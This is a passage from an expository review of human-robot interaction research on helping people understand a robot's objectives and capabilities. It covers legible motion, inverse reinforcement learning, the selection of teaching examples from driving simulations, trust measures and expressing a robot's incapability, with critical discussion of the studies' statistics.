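# Communicating a robot's objectives and capabilities to people

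## What people need to know about a robot, and how their understanding is measured

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together and share space. One of its long-running problems is that a person near a robot has to predict what it will do and judge what it can do, usually without seeing its software. Researchers call the person's internal picture of how the robot acts a mental model. Much of the work since 2013 has looked for ways to make this model accurate sooner than everyday exposure would.

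Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn, but another car is in the way. The self-driving car brakes hard and merges behind it instead of speeding up to get in front. A passenger who knows that the self-driving car puts safety far above speed expects the braking, but one who doesn't is startled and perhaps frightened, although nothing has gone wrong.

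The startled passenger misunderstands the car's objective, the function it tries to maximise, which determines how it trades speed against distance from other cars. Capability is what the car can do, and how reliably, whatever its objective. A person can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose a small delivery robot carries parcels along pavements. Its owner knows that it keeps well clear of people even when this makes a parcel late, and so sends it out at dusk without worrying. But its camera cannot pick out dark clothing in poor light, and it drives into someone. The owner understood the objective but overestimated the capability. A neighbour has often watched the robot pass through a narrow gate and knows that it fits. One day two people stand talking by the gate, and the neighbour waits there for a parcel, but the robot goes the long way round. The neighbour was right that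 it could come through, but did not realise that, under its objective, the time saved was not worth passing so close to people.

People want to know about both a robot's objectives and its capabilities. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions that the participants would want such a robot to answer. Questions about capabilities made up 12.6% of the total, second only to questions about the details of what the robot had done (21.4%). The questions that participants rated most important were about how the robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations and how it makes sure that its actions are correct. Why-questions, a main focus of research on explainable AI, ranked second from last in importance. These are stated preferences, and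 they don't show that an answer would help anyone predict what a robot will do, though a question about a hypothetical situation is more or less a request for a prediction.

Knowing what a robot can do matters more as robots accept a wider range of requests. A robot foundation model is a general-purpose learned model that controls a robot across many tasks. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that users will inevitably ask for tasks on which nobody has trained or tested the model. Someone who asks a robot to put a vase on a shelf knows the goal, but not whether the robot will drop the vase.

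### The basic terms, with one delivery robot

A state is the situation at one moment, including where the delivery robot is, how fast it is moving, and where the people around it are. An action is what the robot does next, such as turning left. The robot's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one stretch of behaviour, such as the whole drive from the shop to a front door.

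The objective usually takes the form of a reward function, a weighted sum of features:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is a measurable feature of the behaviour and each θ is its weight. The features can be as complicated as the designer needs. Suppose the delivery robot has two features, seconds taken and the number of people it passes closely, with weights of −1 and −10. On a busy street, the straight route takes 30 seconds and has three close passes, which totals −60. A detour takes 45 seconds with no close passes, which totals −45, so the robot takes the detour. If the weight on close passes were −3, the straight route would total −39 and the robot would take it instead.

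At the corner where the two routes split, these totals are also Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward expected after taking it. With the original weights, the Q-value is −60 for going straight and −45 for turning. (Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that early rewards count for more.) Researchers call a state critical when the choice of action makes a large difference to the outcome.

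Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to maximise it. A bystander who sees the robot take the detour can work out that it spent an extra 15 seconds to avoid three close passes, so its penalty for each pass must be at least as large as its penalty for 5 seconds of delay. That rules out a weight of −3 but leaves both −6 and −60 possible.

Machine teaching means choosing the examples that will best teach a given learner a known target. A teacher who knows the robot's weights could add a second street, where a single close pass saves 12 seconds. The robot goes straight on there, so it treats a pass as no worse than a 12-second delay. Together, the two streets show that the weight is between 5 and 12. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest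 set of demonstrations for a given model of the student. When the student is a person, this model is called the user model. It is an assumption about how the person generalises from examples, and it may be wrong.

### Legible and predictable motion

Modern work on this problem starts with the narrower question of whether a person can tell what a robot is reaching for before it gets there. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Legible motion lets an observer who sees the movement infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. An extended journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), compares the two to handwriting. People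 make some effort to write legibly for other readers but use an easier handwriting in a diary. The easier handwriting is predictable because friends who opened the diary would expect it.

The mathematics rests on the principle of rational action, a finding from psychology that people expect others to pursue goals efficiently. Efficiency here means a low value of some cost C, such as the length of the path. The most predictable trajectory is then simply the cheapest one to the goal. For legibility, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the movement seen so far. The chance of seeing that part, if the goal is G, is the share of all trajectories to G that begin with it, where costlier trajectories count exponentially less. Replacing the sum over all trajectories with the single cheapest one gives:

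P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(movement so far) + V(here, G) − V(start, G)])

V is the minimum path cost between two points, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The term in square brackets is the distance the robot has wasted so far if it is heading for G. The more waste a goal implies, the less believable it becomes.

For example, the delivery robot starts 10 metres from each of two doors, A and B, which are about 8 metres apart, and the formula compares distances in metres. The robot drives 4 metres straight towards A, which leaves it 6 metres from A and 7.9 from B. It has wasted no distance if it is going to A, but 1.9 metres if it is going to B. If both doors were equally likely at the start, the formula gives A a probability of about 87%. If the robot instead swings wide, away from B, for the same 4 metres, it ends up 6.3 metres from A and 9.0 from B, and the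 probability of A rises to about 94%. The swing is more legible but less predictable, because it adds 0.3 metres to the trip that an observer who already knew the goal would not expect. To generate legible motion, the robot adjusts its whole path to raise this probability, with most weight on the early part.

In the 2013 experiments, people watched the first part of a reaching movement, named the goal and rated their confidence. The results supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict. In the journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa restricted the planner to paths close to the expected one, because they found that exaggerating the motion too much confuses people and lowers their confidence. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2015 follow-up by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, found that legible motion made physical collaboration more fluent. *Legible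 Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that share control with a person and must guess what the person wants. When the motion made the robot's guess visible, users handed over control earlier and used 27% less effort.

In a corridor, people may need to know which side a robot will pass on, rather than its goal as assumed so far. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway past an oncoming robot. Driving efficiently towards one end of a corridor already rules out the other end, so the predictable path is also the most legible one, and a pedestrian learns nothing useful from it. When the robot signalled its passing side, it and the pedestrian had settled on a comfortable clearance between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds before they were closest. When it signalled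 its destination, they did so only 0.08 seconds before, no better than with no signalling. The researchers added this timing measure after the fact, but the smoothness of people's walking also favoured signalling the side.

### Learning a robot by watching it

The legibility formula assumes that the observer knows the robot's cost function. *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) tested whether people can learn it by watching, under conditions meant to make learning easy. The only task was for HERB, a two-armed robot, to reach for a bottle on a table. The researchers divided the table into 15 bottle positions, showed 25 people HERB's movement for 13 of them, from simplest to most complex, and asked them to try to learn how it moves. Before and after this training, participants imagined how HERB would move in six test situations, then said which of three recorded movements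 matched what they had imagined.

Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. It reached 84% for bottle positions shown in the examples, but did not improve for the two positions left out of the examples, which were at the limits of the task. Participants were still confident that they could predict what HERB would do in new situations, with an average of 5.8 on a 7-point scale.

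The researchers then changed the cost function so that HERB moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, contrary to how people reach. A new group's accuracy rose from 34% to 48%. When the test included the more natural movement, people still chose it slightly more often than the one they had watched during the session. More examples did not improve accuracy, which was lower after 29 than after 13, though the researchers say this drop may be due to chance.

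In a final experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they felt was safe while its arm moved. After familiarisation they stood about 7 inches closer, and half of them stood too close. Better prediction brought some over-trust, although the statistical evidence for this is marginal and the sample was small.

To explain why people learned so little that carried over, *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the training as partly repetition and argues that learners also need contrast, meaning examples of what the robot does not do. A related explanation, which most of the later methods build on, is that many scenes contain very little information about the robot's objective. On an empty street, the delivery robot takes the straight route whether its penalty for passing close to someone is 3 or 10. A bystander who knows which door it is heading for,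 and has watched it arrive a hundred times, may still not know what it will do when a crowd is in the way.

Legible motion doesn't solve this, because the 2013 formula assumes that the person knows the robot's trade-offs and not its goal. The passenger in the merging car can easily see the goal, a right turn, but can't see how the car weighs safety against speed. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on an open highway, which stays in its lane at the speed limit however much it values distance from others. In most of the 21,216 highway scenes in their simulator, the car can reach its goal without having to deal with the other car at all. Someone who learns from whatever scenes come along will mostly see scenes like these, which is the reason for selecting examples that teach the reward function. People don't need to be able to write the function down, since a rough sense of what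 the robot will give up for what is enough.

### Measures of understanding

Researchers infer a person's mental model of a robot from what the person does or reports, because they can't observe it directly. The most direct test is to show someone a new scene and ask them to predict the robot's action. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), 210 people watched clips of a four-legged robot and chose its next action from six options. With no signal from the robot, about 14% of answers were right, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 44% with leaning and other body movements, and to 88% with written text.

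A person who predicts a robot's behavior correctly may understand its priorities, or may have noticed that the scene looks like an earlier one and copied the answer. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people use different methods of reconstructing a policy in different contexts. Understanding and copying lead to different predictions only when the test scene is far enough from the examples, as with HERB's held-back bottle positions. Predictions about capability are also hard to judge because the outcome is partly chance. The tasks that Sheidlower and colleagues showed to people had an average success rate of about 66%, and the researchers chose at random whether to show a success or a failure, using the real rate for each task. Even a participant who knew every rate exactly would have guessed wrong fairly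 often.

Continuous movement is hard to describe in words, so some studies have people pick the right trajectory from a set. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues offered four trajectories in each of six test scenes and asked participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. Recognising a trajectory is easier than producing one, and how hard it is depends heavily on the alternatives. HERB's unnatural reach would have been easier to identify without the natural one beside it. The signed score also depends on how confident participants tend to be, as well as on what they know. A hesitant participant who gets all six scenes right at a confidence of 2 averages 2, while a bolder one who gets five right and one wrong, all at 6, averages 4.

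People's predictions about a robot matter mostly because people act on them. Most researchers name appropriate trust as the goal, which means relying on a robot where it is able and not where it is unable. The idea comes from studies of industrial automation, and the standard reference is the review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in automation*. According to *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018), people who under-trust a robot interfere when they don't need to and forgo some of what it can do, while people who over-trust it expect correct behaviour in situations it cannot handle and may find out too late to recover.

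Their test showed people a situation and asked whether they would take control. This is close to the decision a supervisor faces, but it measures general caution as well as understanding. In an experiment with the video game Pong, participants who had seen the program play correctly in situations like the dangerous ones still chose to take over almost half the time. Saying yes on a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas grabbing a steering wheel on a motorway might. To be a useful measure, the test has to include both dangerous situations that the robot can handle and ones that it can't, because otherwise a participant who always takes over gets a perfect score.

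Another way to measure understanding is to test whether people can tell which of two robots is better. Huang and colleagues trained one simulated driver for 10,000 iterations and another for 3,000, then checked which one participants favoured. The two crashed at similar rates, about once in 700 time steps and once in 640, but the less trained driver failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had mastered. Ranking the two correctly helps someone choose between them, but a person can do so without knowing which situations the weaker driver fails in, and while trusting both far too much.

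Numerical trust ratings are the easiest measure to collect but probably the least informative on their own. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, and one can change without the other. After familiarisation, HERB's observers stood closer to the arm, although their comfort ratings barely changed (from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7). Cohen and colleagues found that body movements tripled the accuracy of predictions, while confidence fell slightly and trust did not change significantly. In a second hallway study by Goyal and colleagues, 45 people had to answer questions about an audio passage as they walked. They rated all the robots much the same but settled on a passing side earlier with the legible ones.

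A higher trust rating is not good in itself, since people should trust a robot less when it is bad. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test for appropriate trust by varying how trustworthy the system is and measuring how much people rely on it. This test detects methods that make people trust every system more. But Mehrotra (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found continuing disagreement over how to define appropriate trust, so two studies that both report it may have measured different things.

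## Choosing examples that reveal a robot's objective

Huang (2019) writes in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* that a passenger may need hours or even days in a self-driving car to learn how it drives, depending on which situations come up. Huang and colleagues wanted to shorten this process by selecting situations to show the passenger before the first ride, in a simulator if necessary. They reversed the usual roles in inverse reinforcement learning, so that the person infers the machine's reward function by watching it. A program that already has the reward function searches for the behaviour from which the person is most likely to infer it.

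### Teaching a program that makes no mistakes

The search builds on earlier work in which the learner was a program too. Research on machine teaching had dealt only with classification, where an example is an item and its label, until Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended it to tasks that take a series of decisions. Their learner runs IRL. When it sees a robot take action a in some state, it concludes that no other available action b has a higher Q-value there. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, this conclusion is a constraint on the weights:

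θ · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0

θ stands for all the weights together, and μₐ lists the expected total of each feature after the robot takes action a. The dot means multiplying each weight by its feature's total and adding up the results. Each inequality rules out some of the possible weights. The teacher estimates how much of the weight space remains by sampling weights at random and counting how many satisfy all the inequalities, then picks the demonstration that leaves the least.

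In one task, the robot had to reach a corner of a map where dark ground used ten times as much energy as light ground. The algorithm needed only one demonstration, which started the robot where a short route over dark ground and a long route over light ground used nearly the same energy. The robot took the long route. That close choice revealed far more about how much energy dark ground used than a start right beside the light route would have. With random starting points, the learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on the two tasks that used this map, and about 8 times as many on two tasks that used another map.

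These reductions are large, but they are for a learner who knows exactly where the robot went and can work out whether any other route would have scored higher. A passenger sees roughly where the car went and has only a vague idea of the alternatives.

### A model of the person watching

Huang and colleagues treat the person as someone who starts with a range of guesses about the robot's weights and revises them with each example. A guess is a complete set of weights θ, and P(θ) is how strongly the person believes in it beforehand. The person knows which features matter but not how much each one counts. In a scene E, which fixes the lanes, the other car's movements and the robot's starting position, the robot follows the trajectory ξ that is optimal for its true weights θ*. After n scenes, Bayes' rule gives the person's belief:

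P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The teaching problem is to find the scenes E₁, …, Eₙ that maximize P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ). The teacher controls only the scenes, and the robot drives in them as it normally would, without the exaggeration found in legible motion.

The result then depends on the user model, P(ξ | θ), which is how likely the person would find the trajectory if the weights were θ. For an exact-inference learner, like the program that Cakmak and Lopes taught, it equals 1 if no other trajectory in the scene scores higher under θ, and 0 otherwise. A trajectory that is even slightly worse than the best one for some θ therefore eliminates that θ permanently.

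To allow for human imprecision, the researchers replaced this test with a distance d between the trajectory the person saw and the one that would have been optimal under θ. They considered two effects that the distance could have on belief. Under the deterministic effect, the person keeps θ if d is no greater than a tolerance τ and drops it otherwise. Under the probabilistic effect, the person never drops θ entirely, but P(ξ | θ) shrinks in proportion to exp(−λd), where λ sets how quickly. They also considered three ways of measuring the distance:

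- The reward-based distance is the difference in total reward between the two trajectories, calculated with the weights θ. It describes someone who has trouble telling a very good score from the best one.
- The Euclidean distance is the average gap between the two trajectories' positions at each moment. It describes someone who can't tell apart paths that look alike.
- The strategy-based distance is zero if the two trajectories follow the same broad strategy, such as merging behind the other car, and infinite if they don't.

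Both effects give the same result under the strategy-based distance, so there are five approximate models rather than six. The exact learner is the special case with a deterministic effect, a reward-based distance and a tolerance of zero. Combining the probabilistic effect with the reward-based distance gives the same formula as maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method for machines that learn from people. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the demonstrator makes errors, whereas here the demonstrator is perfect and the observer makes the errors.

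A small example shows how much the choice of user model matters. Suppose the delivery robot now has a weight of −1 on each second taken and some other weight on each second spent within two metres of a person. An observer thinks that this other weight could be −0.2, −1 or −5, all equally likely. It is really −1. Someone is standing in a square that the robot has to cross. Going straight past takes 20 seconds, 6 of them near the person. A slightly wider path takes 21 seconds, 4 of them near the person, and going round the edge takes 33 seconds with none. The total rewards are:

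| Weight on time near people | Straight past | Slightly wider | Round the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −21.2 | −21.8 | −33 |
| −1 | −26 | −25 | −33 |
| −5 | −50 | −41 | −33 |

The robot takes the slightly wider path. Only the candidate −1 makes this path the best, so an exact learner raises the probability of −1 from one third to 1.

Suppose instead that the observer judges by eye, with a deterministic effect, a Euclidean distance and a tolerance of 0.5 metres. The wider path, which the observer saw, is on average 0.3 metres from the straight path and 3 metres from the path round the edge. A robot with a weight of −5 would have gone round the edge, so the observer rules out −5. A robot with a weight of −0.2 would have gone straight past, which is within the tolerance, so the observer keeps both −0.2 and −1, with a probability of one half each. Under the probabilistic effect with λ =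 1, the probabilities of −0.2, −1 and −5 are about 41%, 56% and 3%.

A teacher who assumed an exact learner would stop after showing the square, but this observer also needs a scene in which −0.2 and −1 lead to visibly different paths. Suppose there is a queue outside a shop. Driving along it takes 20 seconds, 10 of them near people, and crossing to the other side of the road takes 24 seconds, none of them near people. With a weight of −0.2 the totals are −22 and −24, so a robot with that weight would drive along the queue. With −1 they are −30 and −24, so the real robot crosses the road, and the observer rules out −0.2.

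### Picking the scenes one at a time

The 21,216 scenes in the driving simulator can form about 1.6 trillion sets of three, so the algorithm chooses scenes greedily. It tries every scene, keeps the one that most increases P(θ*), and repeats until it has ten examples or no remaining scene increases it. Choosing a sequence took less than a minute once the optimal trajectories had been computed for 1,000 randomly sampled candidate weightings.

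If the learner is deterministic and starts out thinking all candidates equally likely, this shortcut is guaranteed to do fairly well. The remaining candidates are always equally probable, so P(θ*) is 1 divided by their number, and increasing it means eliminating as many wrong candidates as possible. A scene eliminates the same candidates whenever the person sees it, but earlier scenes may already have eliminated some of them, so showing it later never eliminates more. The number of eliminated candidates therefore has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity, and it never decreases as scenes are added. Under these conditions, a 1978 theorem guarantees that greedy selection eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the number that the best set of the same size would eliminate. Cakmak and Lopes had used the same argument for their teacher.

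The near-optimality guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers the number of candidates eliminated, not the person's final belief. If the best possible set of scenes eliminated all 999 wrong candidates, greedy selection would be guaranteed to eliminate only 632, which could leave the true weights with a probability of 1 in 368. Greedy selection often does far better than this worst case, and for the exact learner its first scene eliminated every wrong candidate. The probabilistic models have no such guarantee.

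The algorithm also needs values for τ and λ, which represent how forgiving the person is. Huang and colleagues chose these values without measuring them. They reasoned that the tolerance can't be huge, because people must be teachable, or tiny, because people probably need more than one or two examples. They chose the power of ten between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ that produced the largest number of distinct examples, provided that the examples after the first added at least 0.1 to the probability of the true weights.

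### The driving study

The simulated car drives on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward function has five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from its initial speed, turning and distance from its goal. The researchers chose weights that make it not especially cautious about other cars. Its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive forward. The scenes differ in this goal, where the other car starts and how the other car moves.

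In 3,536 of the scenes, the other car is in the right lane when the self-driving car is about to merge, and the self-driving car can speed up and merge in front or slow down and merge behind. In 1,768 scenes, the self-driving car can stay behind a car ahead or pass it. In another 1,768, a car follows the self-driving car, which can change lanes or speed up. The remaining 14,144 scenes, two thirds of the total, require no interaction.

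Before involving people, the researchers tried each sequence of scenes on simulated learners. The teacher that assumed exact inference chose only one scene, because every wrong candidate would have produced a trajectory there that was at least slightly different. The exact learner also identified the weights from randomly chosen scenes, while the approximate learners learned very little from them. If people were exact learners, it would hardly matter which scenes they saw, a prediction the study could check. Scenes chosen for a learner with a Euclidean distance worked better than the others when the simulated learner was of a different kind.

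The researchers then recruited 191 people online and excluded 30 who could not say afterwards what the car's two possible goals were. The other 161 were in six groups, one for exact inference and one for each approximate model. Each group watched the scenes that its model had selected. Participants then took the test, which had six new scenes with four options each and used a signed confidence score.

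Performance was modest in every group, with average scores between −2.5 and 1.5 on a scale from −7 to 7. Someone who always answered with a confidence of 5 would average −2.5 by guessing and would need 65% of answers right to average 1.5. The Euclidean models did best and the reward-based ones worst, although the difference between distance measures was marginal (p = 0.07). People apparently judged a trajectory more by how it looked than by what it would score. Whether the effect was deterministic or probabilistic made no significant difference.

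The best model combined the deterministic effect with the Euclidean distance, and its group scored significantly higher than the exact-inference group (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. Huang and colleagues take these results as support for their main hypothesis that allowing for imprecise inference helps, but they add that the kind of imprecision matters.

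The p-value overstates the evidence for the hypothesis. The researchers hadn't predicted which of the five approximate models would work, and they chose the best one to compare with exact inference after seeing the scores. Any of the five could have come out well ahead by luck, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. The exact-inference group was also at a disadvantage because it saw only one scene. The researchers found no relationship between the number of scenes people saw and their scores (r = 0.03), so the number of examples alone can't explain the result. But one scene can show only one of the six strategies in the test, and this turned out to be important.

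### Comparison with random scenes

A passenger could also learn from whatever the car happens to do, so beating an exact-inference teacher doesn't show that teaching is worthwhile. The researchers recruited 33 more people, kept 28, and showed them eight random scenes, the most any other group had seen. On average, fewer than three of eight random scenes involve any interaction with the other car. The group taught with the best approximate model scored higher than the random group, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The exact-inference group appeared to do worse than the random group.

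The random group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But people showed no benefit as large as the 8-fold and 16-fold improvements over random demonstrations that Cakmak and Lopes had found when the learner was a program.

Everyone in the random group saw the same sequence, so the group's results also depended on which sequence was chosen. To avoid an unusually lucky or unlucky draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an exact learner would get from each and took the one in the middle. This probably helped little, because an exact learner can identify the weights from random scenes anyway, and many of the sequences likely tied for first place. The ranking also doesn't measure how useful each sequence would be to a person, and another draw might have given a stronger or weaker comparison.

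### Showing both strategies

Huang and colleagues noticed that people tended to do well on test scenes in which the car used a strategy they had already seen. More surprisingly, people who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than people who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to think it would always merge in front, and did worse on a scene where it merged behind than someone who had not seen it merge in traffic at all.

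An ideal IRL learner would not assume that the car always cuts in. Someone who has worked out roughly how the car weighs closeness against speed should see that it will cut in when there is plenty of room and drop back when there isn't. The mistake looks more like copying the action from the nearest example, which is a rival account of how people learn.

To measure the pattern, the researchers counted "helpful" examples for each strategy. The count is the number of times people saw the strategy or, if they saw only its opposite, the negative of the number of times they saw the opposite. For example, two scenes of merging in front and none of merging behind give a count of 2 for merging in front and −2 for merging behind. This count correlated strongly with the average score on the matching test scene (r = 0.83).

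The correlation of 0.83 is much higher than the 0.03 for the total number of examples, but there are two reasons to expect a weaker relationship in new data. The researchers devised the count after seeing the pattern, then tested it on the same answers. They also correlated group averages, which removes the differences between individuals. There is little reason to expect a correlation near 0.83 when predicting how well an individual passenger will do.

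The coverage idea itself goes back to a 2016 workshop version of the work. There, Huang, Held and colleagues, in *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, had already proposed combining a model of noisy inference with coverage of the robot's possible strategies. In the 2017 form, the algorithm chooses examples that maximise

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of strategies shown)

The factor ν stays at 0 as long as some scene noticeably raises the probability of the true weights. Once no scene does, ν switches to 1, and the algorithm adds scenes that show the missing strategies, choosing those that the user model rates as most informative. A passenger who has seen the car cut in therefore also sees it brake and merge behind.

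A further 63 people took part in a test of this method, and 53 passed the attention check. One group saw scenes chosen by the best approximate model with coverage added. The other saw one random scene for each of the eight strategies (two for each of the four kinds of scene). The first group had the highest average of any group, but its advantage over the original random group was barely significant (p = 0.049). The second group did not do significantly better than the original random group (p = 0.159).

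Huang and colleagues conclude that people learn best when the teacher uses both coverage and the right user model, though they note that they did not correct for multiple hypotheses. Because they compared three methods against the same random group, the usual correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, and the coverage group that beat the random scenes had a p-value of 0.049. The evidence for the user model is weaker still. It rests on that group having beaten the random scenes while the other coverage group did not (p = 0.159), but the two groups could have performed much the same, and the researchers report no direct comparison between them. For coverage as a whole, the paper gives p = 0.07, but the accompanying statistic, F(1,107) = 1.82, corresponds to about 0.18, so either one of the figures is a misprint or the effect is less certain than stated.

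The test favours coverage. The six test scenes contained one case of each strategy in the three kinds of scene where the cars interact, and coverage ensures that people have seen all of these strategies. Two of the four options in each test followed the correct strategy. A person who remembered only that the car sometimes merges behind could rule out the two options that merge in front and guess between the others, which would raise accuracy from 25% to 50% without any understanding of the car's priorities. A fairer test of whether people had grasped the objective would include scenes that call for a strategy they had never seen.

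Coverage is still a reasonable idea. It requires a few extra scenes, and the mistake it guards against could be dangerous on a real road, where a passenger who expects the car always to cut in may be alarmed when it brakes. However, someone has to decide what counts as a strategy. That is easy on a highway with one other car, where each kind of scene has two options, but it would be much harder for a robot that tidies a kitchen. Huang suggests that a program could find the strategies by grouping similar trajectories, but the driving study used hand-written rules.

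### When people differ from the assumed learner

The method assumes that people consider the same features as the robot and are about as forgiving as the chosen τ or λ implies. In the 2019 journal version of the study, Huang and colleagues examined what happens when such assumptions fail. They used simulated learners, so the analysis shows how fragile the method is but not which errors real people make.

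Overlooking a feature seriously impaired learning. When the simulated learner ignored acceleration, for example, the robot's trajectory in half of the selected scenes was no longer the best one under the correct weights on the remaining features. An exact learner then rules out those weights, because the car appears to act irrationally. The approximate learners also learned much less. Considering a feature that the robot ignores did no harm, although the analysis counted any belief about the extra feature as correct.

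In these simulations, the most effective scenes for learners who ignored acceleration were those chosen with the deterministic effect and the Euclidean distance, as in the study with people. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too. This is plausible because they watched videos of the car, and sudden braking is much easier to miss on a screen than from inside a car. If so, the best model may have performed well partly because of how people viewed the car, and a study in a moving simulator could favour a different one.

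An error in the tolerance mattered only when the model set it too low. If learners were twice as forgiving as the model assumed, they hardly narrowed down the candidates, and the probability of the true weights stayed near zero whichever scenes they saw. If they were half as forgiving, the scenes chosen for most of the approximate models still worked well. Huang and colleagues' rule for setting the tolerance was an educated guess, so a teacher would do better to overestimate how forgiving people are than to underestimate it. This would make the lesson longer, with scenes in which different priorities lead to more obviously different behaviour.

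The study with people also tested only one reward function, so it can't show whether the method works for a more timid or more aggressive car. This matters because Huang proposes giving passengers a knob to choose how defensively the car drives, with a set of examples to illustrate each position. A very cautious car might almost always merge behind, leaving few good scenes of it merging in front. People might need different examples to understand it.

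The method also applies directly only to robots that behave optimally for their reward functions. Huang acknowledges that training by imitation or reinforcement learning does not guarantee this. A clip of a robot trained in either way may show a mistake rather than a trade-off its reward function favors, and a person who infers the reward weights from that clip will get them wrong.

Huang and colleagues ended their 2019 analysis by modelling how people had generalised from the scenes they saw. Their hybrid model rates a trajectory as likely only if it fits the weights a person would have inferred and also resembles something the person has already seen the car do in that kind of scene. They compared its predictions with people's confidence ratings from the driving studies. The correlations were 0.34 to 0.40 for the approximate-inference models alone, 0.40 for resemblance alone, and 0.40 to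 0.61 for the hybrids, depending on which inference model they included. This suggests that people relied partly on inferring the weights and partly on resemblance. However, the researchers designed the hybrid in response to the coverage pattern, tested it on ratings from the same studies, and did not use it to choose scenes for a new group of people.

All these user models started from the mathematics of IRL and added allowances for human error. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues criticise methods that select robot behaviour to show people for not drawing on cognitive theories of how people learn concepts. The criticism fits the 2017 models well but is slightly too strong for the 2019 hybrid, which uses an idea from research on how people learn categories, that they compare new cases with remembered ones.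 Narayan's 2025 thesis, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, still describes an apparent limit on how well people learn complicated policies from optimal demonstrations alone, although the participants who reasoned in an IRL-like way made the best predictions.

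## Showing what a robot cannot do

Someone can understand a robot's objective and still not know that a cup is too heavy for its arm. If the robot grips the cup and then stands still, a person watching has to guess whether the cup is too heavy, the battery has run out, or the robot is waiting for permission. Legible motion is of limited help here because it is planned on the assumption that the robot will reach its goal.

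Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, looked for a motion that would show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. Seeing the failure is often not enough, because a robot may get stuck before its movements reveal the task. Earlier researchers had either programmed robots to repeat the failing action, which looks much the same whatever the cause, or designed a gesture by hand for each task. Kwon and colleagues generate the gesture automatically and call it an attempt.

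### How the robot plans an attempt

A person who heaves at a suitcase that won't budge keeps a hand on the handle while the elbow and shoulder rise, and anyone watching can see that the person is trying to lift it. The method produces a similar effect in a robot arm. It needs two positions for the hand: the failure point x_f, beyond which the hand can't move, and the position x_d where it would have finished. For the heavy cup, x_f is where the hand grips the cup and x_d is directly above. The robot carries out the task as usual until its hand reaches x_f. It then follows the trajectory ξ that minimises

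c(ξ; x_f, x_d) + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

while keeping its hand at x_f and avoiding collisions. Each ξₜ is the robot's configuration at time t, which here means its joint angles and the position of its base. The cost c is low when the attempt resembles a success. The other term penalises large jumps from one moment to the next, and λ sets the balance between the two. The configuration can change while the hand stays still because the arm has more joints than it needs to hold the hand in place. People can likewise raise an elbow while keeping a palm flat on a table.

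The hand matters most, but it can't move, so it isn't obvious what should count as resembling a success. Kwon and colleagues tried three cost functions on a simulated PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, and compared the results on two tasks, lifting the heavy cup and pushing a shelf fixed in place.

The configuration-based cost compares the change in joint angles during the attempt with the change that success would have required. A successful push would end with the arm stretched out, but with the hand stuck against the shelf, the robot can stretch its arm only by backing away, which people could mistake for pulling. When the robot tries to lift the cup, its elbow moves down.

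The position-based cost compares how the elbow and shoulder move with how they would have moved in a successful attempt. This works for the cup but not for the shelf. The robot's elbow sticks out to the right at the start of the push and would have moved inwards as the arm straightened. The optimiser exaggerates this sideways shift, which is only a by-product of pushing, so the robot swings to the left.

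The cost that worked for both tasks ignores what the other body parts would have done in a success. It has them imitate the hand instead:

c = Σ d(movement of body part b, x_d − x_f)

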